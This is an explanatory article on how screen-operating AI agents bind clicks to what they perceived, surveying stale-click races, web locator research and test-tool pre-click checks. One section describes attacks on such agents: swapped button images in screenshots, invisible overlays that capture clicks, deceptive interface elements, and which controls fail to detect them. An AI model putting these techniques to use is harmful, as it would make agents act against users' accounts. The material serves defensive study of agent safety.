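# Making computer-use agents act on what they actually perceived

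## How a screen-operating agent sees, decides and clicks

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen by clicking, typing and scrolling. The user describes a task, such as filling in a form or cancelling an order, and the agent works with the same windows and buttons a person would use. Because it needs only a program's interface, the agent can operate software that wasn't designed for AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer models for this purpose.

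The agent looks at the screen, decides what to do, and then clicks. If it misread the screen, or the screen has changed since it looked, it can click something it never chose, with all the permissions of the user's account. Researchers use the word *grounding* for matching a description of a target ("the Submit button") to a particular place or element on the screen. Several techniques try to keep an action tied to what the agent saw, and their value as safety controls depends on which of several different failures occurs. Software testers met many of these problems earlier. Their scripts use rules called locators to find a button, and these break when a page changes. They also have flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others although the code has not changed.

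### Observe, reason, act

The agent works in a loop. The developer's application captures a screenshot and sends it to the model with the task. The model chooses the next action and returns it. Because the model has no direct access to the machine, the application carries out the action, then captures the new screen and sends that back. The loop repeats until the model answers in text instead of requesting another action. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, calls this the "agent loop", and Google's *Computer use* describes the same cycle.

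Suppose a user asks an agent to approve a booking in an office calendar. The screen shows a "Confirm" button 840 pixels from the left edge and 612 from the top, with a "Delete" button just above it. The application captures a screenshot and, after some seconds, the model returns a click at (840, 612). By then a notice has loaded at the top of the page and pushed everything down by one row, so "Delete" is now at (840, 612). The application clicks there and deletes the booking. The model read the screenshot correctly and the application clicked at the coordinates it was given, but the action was stale because the screen had changed since the screenshot was taken.

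The loop may not detect the mistake. In Anthropic's tool, the application can return only "OK" after a click, since the click itself succeeded. The next screenshot may show that the booking is gone, but by then it has been deleted.

Anthropic also lets the model plan a short batch of actions from one screenshot, such as clicking in a search box, typing some words and taking a new screenshot. The application must run the batch in order and stop at the first failure, since typed text goes to whatever the preceding click selected. But a click on the wrong button raises no error, so the typing goes ahead. OpenAI recommends that its model GPT-6 Astra instead write a short script, which can combine actions with loops and conditions. This could help if the script looks for the button again just before clicking it, which it can do without calling the model in between. It could hurt if the script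 only lists fixed positions, because the screenshot they came from becomes more outdated with each action.

### Pictures, trees and two kinds of click

An observation is what the agent receives about the screen at one moment. Screenshots are the most general kind because they work for any program with an on-screen interface. But a screenshot is only a grid of coloured pixels, so the model has to work out where each button is.

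On web pages, an agent can also use the page's underlying structure. A browser builds every page from a tree of elements, the DOM (document object model), in which a button has a type, a label and a place among the other elements. From the DOM the browser derives a simpler accessibility tree, which lists roles, names and states so that screen readers can tell blind users what is on the page. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the application sends the model a text version of this tree with a tag on every element. A search button, for example, appears as the word "button", the name "Search" and the tag ref_4. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten open-source browser agents, also describes hybrids that pair a view of the DOM with a screenshot.

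Actions differ in the same way. A coordinate action targets a position, such as a click at (840, 612), while an element action targets an identified element, even if it has moved. Playwright, a browser-automation tool, gives agents element actions, and the agent identifies the target of every click by a tag from a snapshot of the accessibility tree. In the calendar example, an element action would have clicked "Confirm" even though it had moved down the page.

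Anthropic recommends element references because they survive layout shifts, but a reference holds only until the page navigates or its DOM changes materially. The developer's application, which keeps the list matching tags to elements, must then detect the stale reference and return an error, because Anthropic's service cannot. Anthropic also warns developers in its guide not to renumber tags that the model still holds, since ref_4 could come to refer to "Delete" without warning. Much on-screen content has no useful entry in the tree, including canvas drawings, video, remote-desktop windows and many frames from other sites, so the model uses coordinates for it. Anthropic's tool for whole desktops uses only screenshots and coordinates.

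### When the same action comes to mean something else

Jiang and colleagues give an exact condition for accidents like the one in the calendar. Let $s_{\text{check}}$ be the state of the page when the application captures the observation, and $s_{\text{use}}$ its state when the action takes effect. The agent does not have the state itself, only an observation $o = O(s_{\text{check}})$, and from that observation and its goal it selects an action $a$. Finally, $\text{Bind}(a, s)$ is the concrete element or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. The action has gone astray when

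$$s_{\text{check}} \neq s_{\text{use}} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Bind}(a, s_{\text{check}}) \neq \text{Bind}(a, s_{\text{use}}).$$

The condition holds for the click at (840, 612) because its binding is "Confirm" in the first state and "Delete" in the second. It does not hold for a click on the element "Confirm", because that binding is the same in both states, even though the state has changed just as much.

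The second half of the condition, a changed binding, is enough on its own. The same action in the same state always refers to the same thing, so a changed binding implies a changed state. The first half, a changed state, is still useful because a control can easily test for it by comparing two screenshots, and stop if they differ. But a live screen changes constantly, if only because a clock has advanced, and most of those changes are harmless. A control that tests for a changed *binding* would avoid the needless stops, but it needs information about what the action refers to, which coordinates alone don't contain.

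The definition also covers changes in value. Suppose "Confirm" stays where it was, but the price beside it rises from 90 to 190 euros while the model is thinking. An element action would find the right button but confirm the higher price. Jiang and colleagues count this as a changed binding because the agent's decision referred to the lower price.

The time between the two states is the observation-to-action gap. Most of it is the model's thinking time, commonly several seconds.

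### The file-name race

Computer security has long called this kind of error "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU). A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program then acts as though it still holds.

The classic case concerns files. In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, Bishop and Dilger (1996) studied flaws in Unix programs where a name comes to refer to a different object between one use and the next. In their standard example, a program with administrator rights saves data to a file on behalf of an ordinary user, and should write only where that user could. It first calls *access* to check whether the user may write to the file /tmp/X. If so, it calls *open* on /tmp/X and writes. Between the two calls, an attacker replaces /tmp/X with a link of the same name to the system's password file, so the program writes to the password file instead. Bishop and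 Dilger report that several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw.

They argue that the danger requires two conditions. The program must leave an interval between check and use, and somebody must be able to change what the name refers to during that interval. If /tmp/X had been in a directory the attacker could not alter, the interval would have been harmless. A screen-operating agent always leaves an interval, so the risk depends on what can alter the screen during it, such as a late-loading notice, the owner of a hostile website, or another program on the same machine.

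One remedy is to hold a stable reference. The operating system looks up a path name such as /tmp/X again each time a program uses it. When a program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor that refers directly to that file, and no other process can redirect it. A program that opens the file once and does all its checking and writing through the descriptor works on the same file throughout.

The other remedy is to combine the check and the use in one step. The Linux man-pages' entry for the checking call, *access(2)*, advises programmers not to use it to check permission before opening a file. It is safer for the program to temporarily take on the ordinary user's identity and call *open*. The operating system then checks permission as part of opening the file, which leaves no interval for an attacker to exploit.

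Screen coordinates work like path names, since (840, 612) refers to whatever is there at the time. An element reference is more like a file descriptor, so it still refers to the same element after the layout shifts. But Bishop and Dilger point out that an attacker may leave the name alone and alter the object itself, and a descriptor does not protect against that. Similarly, a web page can change a button's label, price or effect at any time while the button remains the same element.

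Combining the check and the action is even harder on a screen. Jiang and colleagues observe that browsers have no general command that, in one indivisible step, checks whether an element has changed and clicks it only if it hasn't. They suggest that browsers add such a command, or a way to freeze part of a page during a click. For now, a safeguard can run a pre-action check, a test just before the click that can stop it. This shortens the gap between check and click but doesn't eliminate it.

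### Four ways for a click to go wrong

*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) names three causes of a click on the wrong thing: the model misreads the screen, somebody alters the screenshot before the model receives it, or the screen changes between the screenshot and the click. The binding condition covers only the last of these. A "confused deputy" is an old security term for a program that mistakenly misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. The case where the agent correctly reads a deceptive screen needs separate treatment. The calendar example shows how these cases differ.

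| Failure | What the agent means to click | What is at (840, 612) at the time of the screenshot | What receives the click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | "Confirm" | "Delete" | "Delete" |
| Change after reading | "Confirm" | "Confirm" | "Delete" |
| Hidden alteration, by a false picture | "Confirm" | "Delete", which the picture shows as "Confirm" | "Delete" |
| Hidden alteration, by an invisible layer | "Confirm" | "Confirm" | The invisible layer |
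| Deception | A button with the label "Confirm" that in fact deletes | The same button | The same button |

An agent can misread a screen even when there is no attacker and nothing on the screen moves. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) lists ordinary causes. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a very high-resolution display shrinks to about 5 pixels in a screenshot 1,280 pixels wide, and models also confuse similar buttons. Comparing the screen before and after doesn't catch these errors, because the binding was wrong from the start and didn't change.

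Change after reading is the binding condition in its plain form. Nobody has to intend it, though an attacker can arrange it.

In a hidden alteration, something falsifies the screenshot or diverts the click without leaving a visible sign. Liu and colleagues built an attack in which a compromised application swaps the images of two buttons before passing the screenshot to the model. The model reads the screenshot correctly, but the screenshot is false. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, laid a fully transparent layer over a web page during the gap, so that the layer took the click while the page looked unchanged. That attack also meets the binding condition, but it belongs with the hidden alterations because a control that looks at the screen again would not detect it. Accidents can have the same effect. If an application shrinks the screenshot and fails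 to scale the model's coordinates back up, its clicks go to the wrong place even though the model chose the right one.

Deception works on the agent's judgement. The agent correctly reads the label on a real button and clicks it, but the label is false, or a fake warning persuades the agent to press "Delete". Anthropic lists deceptive interface elements among the hostile content that can hijack an agent. Xu separates attacks that mislead the model's reasoning from attacks that leave the reasoning sound and redirect the click. Misreading, change and hidden alteration all lead the agent to click something other than what it thought it was clicking. With deception, the agent clicks exactly what it saw and chose, so a control that only ties actions to observations can't detect the deception.

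### Five measures for a control

The simplest measure of a control is the share of bad clicks in a test that it blocks, which papers call recall or interception rate. The figure means little unless the reader knows which attacks were tested. Xu's pre-action check compares a fresh screenshot with the old one and consults the list of open windows. It stopped all 180 attacks that put a visible window on the screen, but only one of the 45 that used the transparent layer, and it stopped that one by chance.

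This has to be weighed against the false abort rate, the share of harmless actions that the control stops. Papers often report its complement, specificity. Small rates add up over a task. If a check wrongly stops 2% of clicks, independently each time, it will interrupt about a third of twenty-click tasks. Tests also have to be large to show that the rate is low. Xu found no false aborts in 30 harmless trials, which is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. Jiang and colleagues, whose monitor stops an action after any relevant change to the page, acknowledge that self-refreshing advertisements can cause unnecessary pauses.

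The remaining time gap is the interval between the control's last check of the screen and the arrival of the click. Jiang and colleagues measured about 0.13 seconds for their monitor, compared with a planning time they put at around 10 seconds. The shorter gap removes most of the opportunity for accidents, but it may not be short enough to stop an attacker. Xu estimates that raising a window or altering a page takes only tens of milliseconds, so an attacker who knows when the gap occurs has ample time. Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker won't know, because the model's thinking time varies and a website cannot observe it.

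A control also cannot detect some attacks at all, and these should be reported separately from its success rate because an attacker will choose them. For example, comparing screenshots misses a transparent layer at any threshold, and a monitor inside a web page misses a window that another program places over the browser.

The last measure is whether the control depends on the agent's own perception. A model that has misread a screenshot is likely to misread it again when asked to check its work. Liu and colleagues call this circular, because "the same perception drives the safety check". Some controls depend on perception less than others. A second model may avoid the first one's misreading, but a falsified screenshot misleads both. A check that queries the browser for the element at (840, 612) doesn't rely on either model or on a screenshot, but it is of little use on a canvas, because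 the browser returns only the canvas element and not what is drawn inside it.

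## Finding the same button after a web page has changed

The calendar problem also affects test scripts, but over months instead of seconds. A script's locator must still find the same button in the website's next release, after developers have moved, renamed or rebuilt parts of the page. Researchers have compared many ways of building locators and measured how often each one fails to find the button. They have given less attention to how often it picks a different button, which matters more for an agent.

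### How one new row breaks a locator

An absolute XPath is a locator that gives the full path from the top of the DOM to an element. *Using Multi-Locators to Increase the Robustness of Web Test Cases* (Leotta, Stocco and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a page that lists a user's name, surname and mobile number in a table. The number is in the second cell of the third row, so its absolute XPath is `/html/body/table/tr[3]/td[2]`. The next release inserts a row for gender above it. The number moves to the fourth row, but the locator still points to the third, which now contains "Male". The script gets no error because the path still leads to a real element.

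An absolute XPath therefore has the same weakness as a screen coordinate, because it selects whatever occupies the position. Starting the path from a nearby id helps only partly. The locator `//*[@id="userInfo"]/tr[3]/td[2]` still works after changes above the table, but it counts rows, so it returns the gender, as the absolute path does.

Leotta and colleagues tested this on six open-source web applications, including a bug tracker and a meeting-room booking system. They chose 675 elements that existed in both an older and a newer release, built locators on the older release and tried them on the newer one. Absolute XPaths failed for 67% of the elements, and paths that start from an id failed for 49%.

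### Refining a rule until it matches one element

ROBULA+, an algorithm from the same group, looks for a short expression that matches only the target. It starts with `//*`, which matches every element on the page, and adds details, such as an element type, an attribute or a piece of text, until only the target matches. It prioritizes details that seldom change and uses a blacklist to exclude the most fragile ones. For the mobile number, it produces `//*[contains(text(),'123456789')]`, which matches any element whose text contains that number. This locator still works after the gender row is added, but it would break if the phone number changed.

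Locators from ROBULA+ failed for 12% of the 675 elements, compared with 16% for those from Selenium IDE, a common tool for recording tests. In *Robula+*, Leotta, Stocco and Ricca (2016) report that its locators were 90% less fragile than absolute locators and 63% less fragile than Selenium IDE's.

ROBULA+'s ranking of details is a general guess about websites that may not hold for a particular site. *Sidereal* (Leotta, Ricca and Tonella, 2021) replaced the guess with statistics from earlier versions of the same application. On 611 locators from six applications, it produced 55% fewer broken locators than ROBULA+.

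### Letting several locators vote

Different locators tend to break for different reasons, so Leotta and colleagues combined five of them in a vote. Each locator $l$ has a weight $w_l$ between 0 and 1, which stands for its reliability. If $L_e$ is the set of locators that return element $e$ and nothing else, the vote for $e$ is

$$v(e) = 1 - \prod_{l \in L_e} (1 - w_l).$$

In the table example, three locators count rows and return the gender, while two rely on the text and return the phone number. If every weight is 0.5, the gender scores $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$ and the phone number $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$, so the formula picks the wrong element. The formula assumes that the locators fail independently, but the three that count rows all fail for the same reason.

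Better weights can correct this. Leotta and colleagues give the absolute XPath 0.25, the path from an id 0.5, and the three more advanced locators 0.9 each. The gender then scores 0.9625 and the phone number 0.99, so the phone number wins narrowly. In the experiment, they learned the weights for each application from the other five, and the weighted vote failed for 8% of the elements. The lowest failure rate any vote could have achieved was 7%, because all five locators were wrong for that share of the elements.

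After each vote, the method also repairs the losing locators to point to the winning element. It made 848 correct repairs and 66 incorrect ones. An incorrect repair is worse than a single wrong choice because the next release starts with a locator for the wrong element.

### Scoring every element on the page

In *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation*, Nass, Alégroth and colleagues (2022) dropped the requirement that a locator match exactly one element. Their method, Similo, stores 14 properties of the target and compares them with those of every visible element on the new page. Each property comparison gives a similarity between 0 and 1, which Similo multiplies by a weight. It adds up the weighted similarities for each element and returns the element with the highest total. The weight is 1.5 for the five properties the researchers considered most stable or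 distinctive and 0.5 for the other nine, so a perfect match scores 12.

Nass and colleagues tested Similo on the home pages of 40 popular websites, using copies from the Internet Archive that were one to five years apart. Similo failed to locate 12% of 598 elements, compared with 35% for ROBULA+ and 79% for absolute XPaths. Multi-locator voting failed for 24%, even though they counted it as successful whenever any of its five locators was right.

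Similo can go wrong, as the following example shows. Suppose the target is a mail program's "Archive" button, which has the id b1 and sits in a toolbar with "Forward", "Label", "Flag" and "Spam". A redesign changes its id to b7 and moves it more than 100 pixels, into a toolbar with four different neighbours. A "Delete" button with the id b8 takes the Archive button's old place. All the buttons have the same type, style and size, and none has a name, a link or an alternative text, so those last three properties contribute nothing.

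Text similarity is one minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer text. Turning "Archive" into "Delete" takes six edits, so their similarity is $1 - 6/7 = 0.14$. Nearby-word similarity is the share of the five toolbar labels that match. Location similarity falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 100 pixels.

| Property | Weight | Similarity of the moved "Archive" | Similarity of "Delete" in the old place |
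|---|---|---|---|
| Element type | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Visible text | 1.5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Nearby words | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Id | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Name | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Style class, button status, area, shape | 0.5 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Location | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Absolute XPath (one character differs for "Archive") | 0.5 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Path from the nearest id (one character differs for both) | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
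| Link address, alternative text | 0.5 each | 0 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | **6.22** | **6.35** |

Similo would choose "Delete", although "Archive" is still on the page with the same label. "Archive" leads by 1.29 points on the label, but "Delete" gains slightly more than that by matching the old location and neighbours.

Nass and colleagues found a real case like this on the shopping site AliExpress, where the link "Home & Garden" had become "Home". In a simplified calculation that weighted four properties equally, the wrong link, "Home Improvement", scored 3.21 and the correct link scored 3.12.

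### Refusing a doubtful match

Similo always returns an element, even if the target has not loaded yet or no longer exists. Nass and colleagues suggest setting a minimum score and reporting that nothing was found if no element reaches it. In the mail example, a minimum of 60% of the maximum score, or 7.2 points, would reject both buttons. Requiring the top candidate to lead the runner-up by half a point would also prevent the click, since "Delete" leads by only 0.13. With either rule, the agent would stop instead of clicking the wrong button, though it still would not find "Archive".

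Either rule can fail to stop a wrong match. If the redesign had removed "Archive", the runner-up would be the neighbouring "Forward" button, with about 5.7 points if it is 90 pixels away. "Delete" would then meet the required margin, and only the minimum score would stop it. If the website numbers its buttons by position and "Delete" inherits the id b1, the score for "Delete" rises to 7.91, which passes both rules even with the real "Archive" still on the page.

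A strict minimum score also rejects many correct matches. *Robust web element identification for evolving applications by considering visual overlaps* (Nass, Alégroth and colleagues, 2023) tested several minimums on 1,163 matching pairs of elements and an equal number of random non-matching pairs. With a minimum of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, Similo accepted 90% of the true matches, but about a fifth of the pairs it accepted were wrong. With a minimum of 0.6, it accepted almost no wrong pairs but only 27% of the true matches. An agent that required a score of 0.6 would refuse most of its correct clicks on pages that had changed as much as those in the study.

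Random pairs are also an easy test, because a randomly chosen element seldom resembles the target as closely as "Delete" does here. And a real page offers hundreds of chances for a mistake. Kluge and Stocco (2025) calculate in *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* that a method which correctly rejects 97% of non-matching elements, independently each time, has almost no chance of rejecting all 799 wrong candidates on a page with 800. Picking the highest-scoring element avoids this problem, but the method then needs another way to recognise that the target is missing.

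### Overlapping elements and language models

A single visible button is often several DOM elements on top of each other, such as a frame, an icon and a label. The 2023 study of minimum scores introduced an extension, VON Similo, that treats them as a unit. It groups two elements if the area they share is more than 85% of the area they cover together. For each property, it then compares all the values in the old group with all those in the new one and keeps the best match. If a redesign changes the label's id but not the frame's, the group still has a matching id.

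VON Similo classified 94.1% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 82.3% for Similo. Kluge and Stocco repeated the comparison on a more realistic task, picking one element from the whole page. On 809 elements from the original Similo experiment, VON Similo picked the exact element in 77.5% of cases and Similo in 86.6%. When any overlapping element counted as correct, VON Similo scored 89.2% and Similo 88.9%. Overlapping elements are usually interchangeable for a click, but to type text, the script needs the input field itself, not the frame around it.

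None of these scores takes account of meaning. Similo compares "Save" and "Store" by their letters, which are mostly different. To account for meaning, *Improving web element localization by using a large language model* (Nass, Alégroth and Feldt, 2023) used VON Similo to rank the elements, then gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the top ten and the stored properties of the target. GPT-4 had to return the number of the most similar candidate. On 804 elements from 48 websites, failures fell from 70 with VON Similo alone to 40 with GPT-4 added. GPT-4 found 40 elements that the score alone had missed, but missed ten that the score had found.

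In 13 cases the right element was not among the ten candidates, and the prompt gave the model no way to answer "none of these". The model matched "Account" to "Store Locator", explaining that no other candidate had the right text. It called "Sign up" closely related to "Log in" because both are account actions, but that reasoning would also make "Delete" closely related to "Archive". The researchers found no pattern in the explanations that separated right choices from wrong ones.

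A current model would probably choose better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but it would still need the option not to choose. Using GPT-4 was also slower, at about 1.9 seconds per element compared with 0.03 seconds for the score alone. In an agent, that delay would lengthen the gap between observation and action.

### Shorter intervals, fewer errors

Most tests run daily or weekly, so using versions years apart makes the task unusually hard. Kluge and Stocco built a larger benchmark from the home pages of 30 websites, with 16 versions of each, four months apart. It contains 10,376 pairs of elements, and the usual locators had broken in 2,012 of them.

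The original Similo picked the exact element in 99.0% of all pairs, and in 95.8% of those with broken locators. Kluge and Stocco then adjusted the properties and weights with an automatic search, and combined Similo with VON Similo. This raised the accuracy for broken locators to 98.8%. They warn that the new weights may fit these websites too closely.

The remaining errors resemble the mail example. The method could mistake a new "Sign up" button for "Log in" if it was in exactly the old "Log in" position, despite the different text. Icons that swapped places also caused mistakes, because the method compares DOM properties, not pictures.

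### "Not found" and "wrong element found"

*Erratum* (Brisset, Rouvoy and colleagues, 2021) concludes that when a search fails, reporting no match is always better than returning the wrong element, because it alerts the developer. The script stops at the failed search, so the tester knows where to look. If the search returns the wrong element instead, the script continues, and the test may fail several steps later or even pass for the wrong reason.

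A wrong click matters more for an agent than for a test. In a test, it usually spoils a result, and the tester can run the test again. An agent works in a user's real account, where clicking "Delete" instead of "Archive" removes the message.

Most of the studies nevertheless combine both outcomes in one failure rate. Nass and colleagues count an element as "non-located" whether Similo finds nothing or finds the wrong thing. Kluge and Stocco explain the difference carefully, but they report only how often each method was right. Only Brisset and colleagues counted wrong matches and missing matches separately, when they compared their tool, also named Erratum, with WATER, an older tool that looks for the most similar element of the same type. Erratum matches the whole old DOM with the whole new one, so a menu it recognises with confidence helps it find the items inside.

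Similo always returns an element, and GPT-4 had to choose one, so whenever they failed, they picked the wrong element. The weighted vote failed on 55 elements. Leotta and colleagues list 150 locators that it could not repair. At five locators per element, that means it returned nothing for 30 elements and the wrong element for the other 25.

| Method and test | Elements | Not found | Wrong element found |
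|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote, two releases of six applications | 675 | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Similo, versions one to five years apart | 598 | 0% | 12.0% |
| Similo, versions four months apart | 10,376 | 0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4 choosing among ten candidates | 804 | 0% | 5.0% |
| WATER, artificially altered pages | 49,305 | 3.5% | 54.4% |
| Erratum, the same altered pages | 49,305 | 4.0% | 9.0% |
| Erratum, archived versions of real pages | 34,421 | 12.8% | 8.9% |

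The rows come from different pages and intervals, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Some of the "wrong" elements, such as an icon inside the right button, would be harmless in practice. The last row is an estimate, because Brisset and colleagues checked only a sample of 366 cases where the two tools disagreed and assumed both were right when they agreed.

The table shows that a tool can have a low failure rate and still often click the wrong element. On the altered pages, WATER and Erratum reported finding no match about equally often, but WATER chose a wrong element six times as often as Erratum. On the real pages, people who reviewed a sample of Erratum's "not found" reports could not find a matching element in most cases either, so many of those reports were correct.

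### From test scripts to agents

An agent that can read the DOM could use the same methods. When it chooses a button, its software could store the button's text, type, id and neighbours, then search for the same combination just before clicking. Unlike a stored element reference, this search could find a button that the page had rebuilt as a new element. The page would have only seconds to change, so most properties should still match and a strict minimum score should cause fewer false aborts. That is a guess, because the shortest interval in these experiments was about a week.

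However, the search only works if it starts from the right element. A tester has already chosen that element on a working version of the page, and the locator only has to find it again. An agent is often seeing the page for the first time, so it has no earlier version to compare, only the user's request and the model's reading of the screen. If the model mistakes "Delete" for "Archive", the software will store the properties of "Delete" and later give the wrong button a perfect match score.

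The experiments also don't show how well most of these methods recognise that a target has gone, because Leotta and colleagues, Nass and colleagues, and Kluge and Stocco all chose elements that existed in both versions of the page. Buttons often disappear from live pages, as when an order ships and can no longer be cancelled. A method that always returns the best match will then return the wrong element.

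The changes in these studies were also ordinary redesigns, not attempts to mislead the script. All 14 of Similo's properties come from the page itself, so a hostile website could get a high score for a harmful button by copying the text, id and position of the one the agent is looking for.

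## Acting too early in interface tests, and the checks made before a click

A test script can have a correct locator and still fail because it acts too early. It may look for a label that the server hasn't created yet, or click a button while a fading dialog still covers it. The outcome depends on how fast the network and the machine are, which makes the test flaky. Test tools now run a series of checks just before each click. An agent can use the same checks only if it clicks on elements instead of coordinates.

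### What makes interface tests flaky

Romano, Song and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests*, examined 235 flaky tests from 62 web and Android projects. To find the web tests, they searched the descriptions of 2.6 million code changes from GitHub for words such as "flaky" and "intermittent". They read the 3,516 matches and found 152 flaky interface tests. The other 83 tests came from closed reports of Android problems. At least two people inspected each case.

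This method finds only the flaky tests that a developer noticed and wrote about, so the sample would not include a test that clicked the wrong button and passed anyway.

| Group of causes | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous waiting | 106 (45%) | The script uses a label before the server has created it |
| Logic of the test script | 45 (19%) | An earlier test has left data behind |
| Environment | 44 (19%) | One browser opens a smaller window, which cuts off a menu |
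| Use of the testing tool | 40 (17%) | The tool turns a tap into a long press |

"Asynchronous" means the script starts an operation and continues without waiting for the result. This caused 52% of the flaky web tests and 33% of the Android ones. The share seems to be lower outside interfaces. Hashemi, Tahir and Rasheed (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript*, attributed 19.6% of 358 code changes to it, and most of the changes they collected came from Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. They sorted causes differently, though, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

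Romano and colleagues divide the waiting problems into three forms. The most common, found in 61 tests, is acting before the page has finished *rendering* an element (drawing it on the screen). In one project, the script waited for a button to appear before clicking it, but a dialog's grey background sometimes still covered the button. Another 26 tests depended on the timing of an *animation*, such as a chart whose bars were still moving when the script checked their positions. The other 19 used something that was still *loading over the network*.

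The long press in the table came from a test of Firefox Lite, an Android browser. The script tapped a shortcut to open a website, but the testing tool registered a long press, so a "Remove" menu opened instead. The tap landed on the right icon, so checking the target would not have caught the error.

### How long to wait

Developers rewrote the logic of 75 of the 235 tests and changed how 64 others waited. They removed or disabled another 73, which stopped the false alarms but left that behavior untested. In 21 cases, they only added or lengthened a fixed pause. One project raised a pause from 3 to 10 seconds, which made the failure rarer without removing its cause.

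A fixed pause is hard to get right because loading times vary. The script acts too early if the page takes longer to load than the pause lasts, and otherwise wastes whatever time is left after the page is ready. Suppose a page is usually ready after 0.3 seconds, but one load in 50 takes 4 seconds. A one-second pause fails on 2% of loads and wastes 0.7 seconds on the others. A five-second pause always works here, but it wastes 4.7 seconds on a normal load, or about a minute and a half over twenty steps. Selenium, a project that makes browser-testing tools, warns developers about both problems.

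Developers use fixed pauses anyway. In *Time-based Repair for Asynchronous Wait Flaky Tests in Web Testing*, Pei, Sohn and colleagues (2023) collected 49 web tests with waiting problems that they could reproduce by running each test 100 times. Developers had repaired 31 by adding or lengthening a wait, and 18 by waiting for a particular element. Pei and colleagues suspect that it is often hard to work out which element to wait for. In the 15 tests where a fixed wait had been too short, developers increased the average wait from 466 to 1,282 milliseconds.

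Many of the new waits were longer than necessary. Pei and colleagues built a tool, TRaf, that takes candidate wait times from similar code in the same project and searches for a shorter one. If 250 milliseconds fails and 1,500 works, TRaf runs the test 100 times at 875 and keeps halving the range until it is less than 5 milliseconds wide. The resulting tests ran 20% faster on average than the developers' versions. But a test that passes 100 times could still have a failure rate of nearly 3%. The search in this example would also take eight rounds, or 800 runs, and an agent on an unfamiliar page can't repeat a purchase that many times to find the right wait.

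For an agent, a pause helps only if it comes before the screenshot, where it gives the page time to settle. If the agent pauses between the screenshot and the click, the page has more time to change.

### Waiting for a condition, or for the page to settle

A conditional wait repeatedly checks whether a condition is true and continues as soon as it is. Selenium's "implicit wait", for example, keeps searching for an element until the element exists or a time limit runs out. On the page above, this wait would last about 0.3 seconds on a normal load and 4 seconds on a slow one.

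Choosing the right condition to wait for is difficult. The script that clicked through the grey background waited until its button was displayed, but it needed to wait until the button could receive a click. A condition can also be true too early. Playwright's *Supported click scenarios*, notes for an older version of the tool, gives the example of a list with an "Apply filters" button. Clicking the button fetches new data, removes all the items and inserts new ones. If the script then waits for a list item to exist, the wait ends immediately because the old items are still there, and the script may click one of them. The notes recommend waiting for the server's response instead.

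Another approach is to wait until the page has stopped changing. Lucid's *Why Selenium Clicks Fail* (2020) describes a button that shrinks as it appears. Selenium aims at the centre of an element, so the right place to click moves as the button shrinks. Lucid solves this by waiting until the button's size stops changing.

But an element that is still now may move later. The older Playwright notes describe an animation that pauses halfway, so the tool treats the pause as the end and may click the wrong element. The "Confirm" button in the calendar example was also still until the notice loaded above it. If a button never stops moving, Playwright waits until its time limit and gives up, although a person could sometimes have clicked it. Testers can reduce these problems by switching animations off, and researchers have trained models to judge when a screen has settled.

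| Method | When it works well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause | Loading times hardly vary | Too short on a slow load, wasteful on a fast one |
| Wait for a condition | The script's author knows what must happen first | The condition becomes true too early or never |
| Wait for the page to settle | Movement ends soon after loading | A pause looks like the end, or the movement never ends |

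### What a test tool checks before it clicks

Playwright builds several waits into each click. As Playwright's *Auto-waiting* explains, a click on an element goes ahead only if all of these conditions hold:

1. **One match:** The locator finds exactly one element.
2. **Visible:** The element has a size above zero and the page hasn't hidden it. A fully transparent element still counts as visible, and so does one that lies under something else.
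3. **Stable:** The element has kept the same position and size for at least two consecutive animation frames. On a typical display, that is about a sixtieth of a second from one frame to the next.
4. **Enabled:** The page hasn't disabled the element, as a form might do with "Submit" until the user has filled in every field.
5. **Receives events:** A click at the chosen point would reach this element and not another one on top of it.

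If a condition doesn't hold, Playwright keeps trying until a time limit and then returns an error.

The last check is called a *hit test*. When elements overlap, the browser sends a click to one of them, usually the topmost. A hit test gets that element from the browser and compares it with the intended one. An icon or label inside the intended button normally counts as part of the button.

Selenium uses WebDriver, a standard for controlling browsers. W3C, the web standards body, set out the steps of a WebDriver click in 2018. The script finds an element and receives a reference to it. When the script asks for a click, the driver checks whether the element is still part of the page. If not, the driver returns the error "stale element reference". Otherwise it scrolls the element into view and performs a hit test at the centre of the visible part. If something else covers that point, it returns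 "element click intercepted". If the test succeeds, the driver moves the pointer there, then presses and releases the button.

A stale-element error can occur even when the button still appears on the page, because the page may have rebuilt it as a new element that looks exactly the same. Selenium's *Understanding Common Errors* notes that the driver does not look for the element again automatically, so the script must. For an agent, stopping at this error would be a false abort, but a safe one, since the click hasn't happened yet.

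### A late cookie banner

Suppose a script is about to click "Continue" at the bottom of a shop's page when a cookie banner slides in. The banner's "Accept all" button now covers "Continue".

Playwright's first four checks still succeed. There is one "Continue" button, and it has a normal size, isn't moving and is enabled. Only the hit test fails, because "Accept all" would receive the click. Playwright therefore waits for the banner to go away, while WebDriver returns "element click intercepted".

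The banner could also arrive in the short gap between WebDriver's hit test and the press and release. Lucid warns that the press or release can reach the wrong element if the target is moving.

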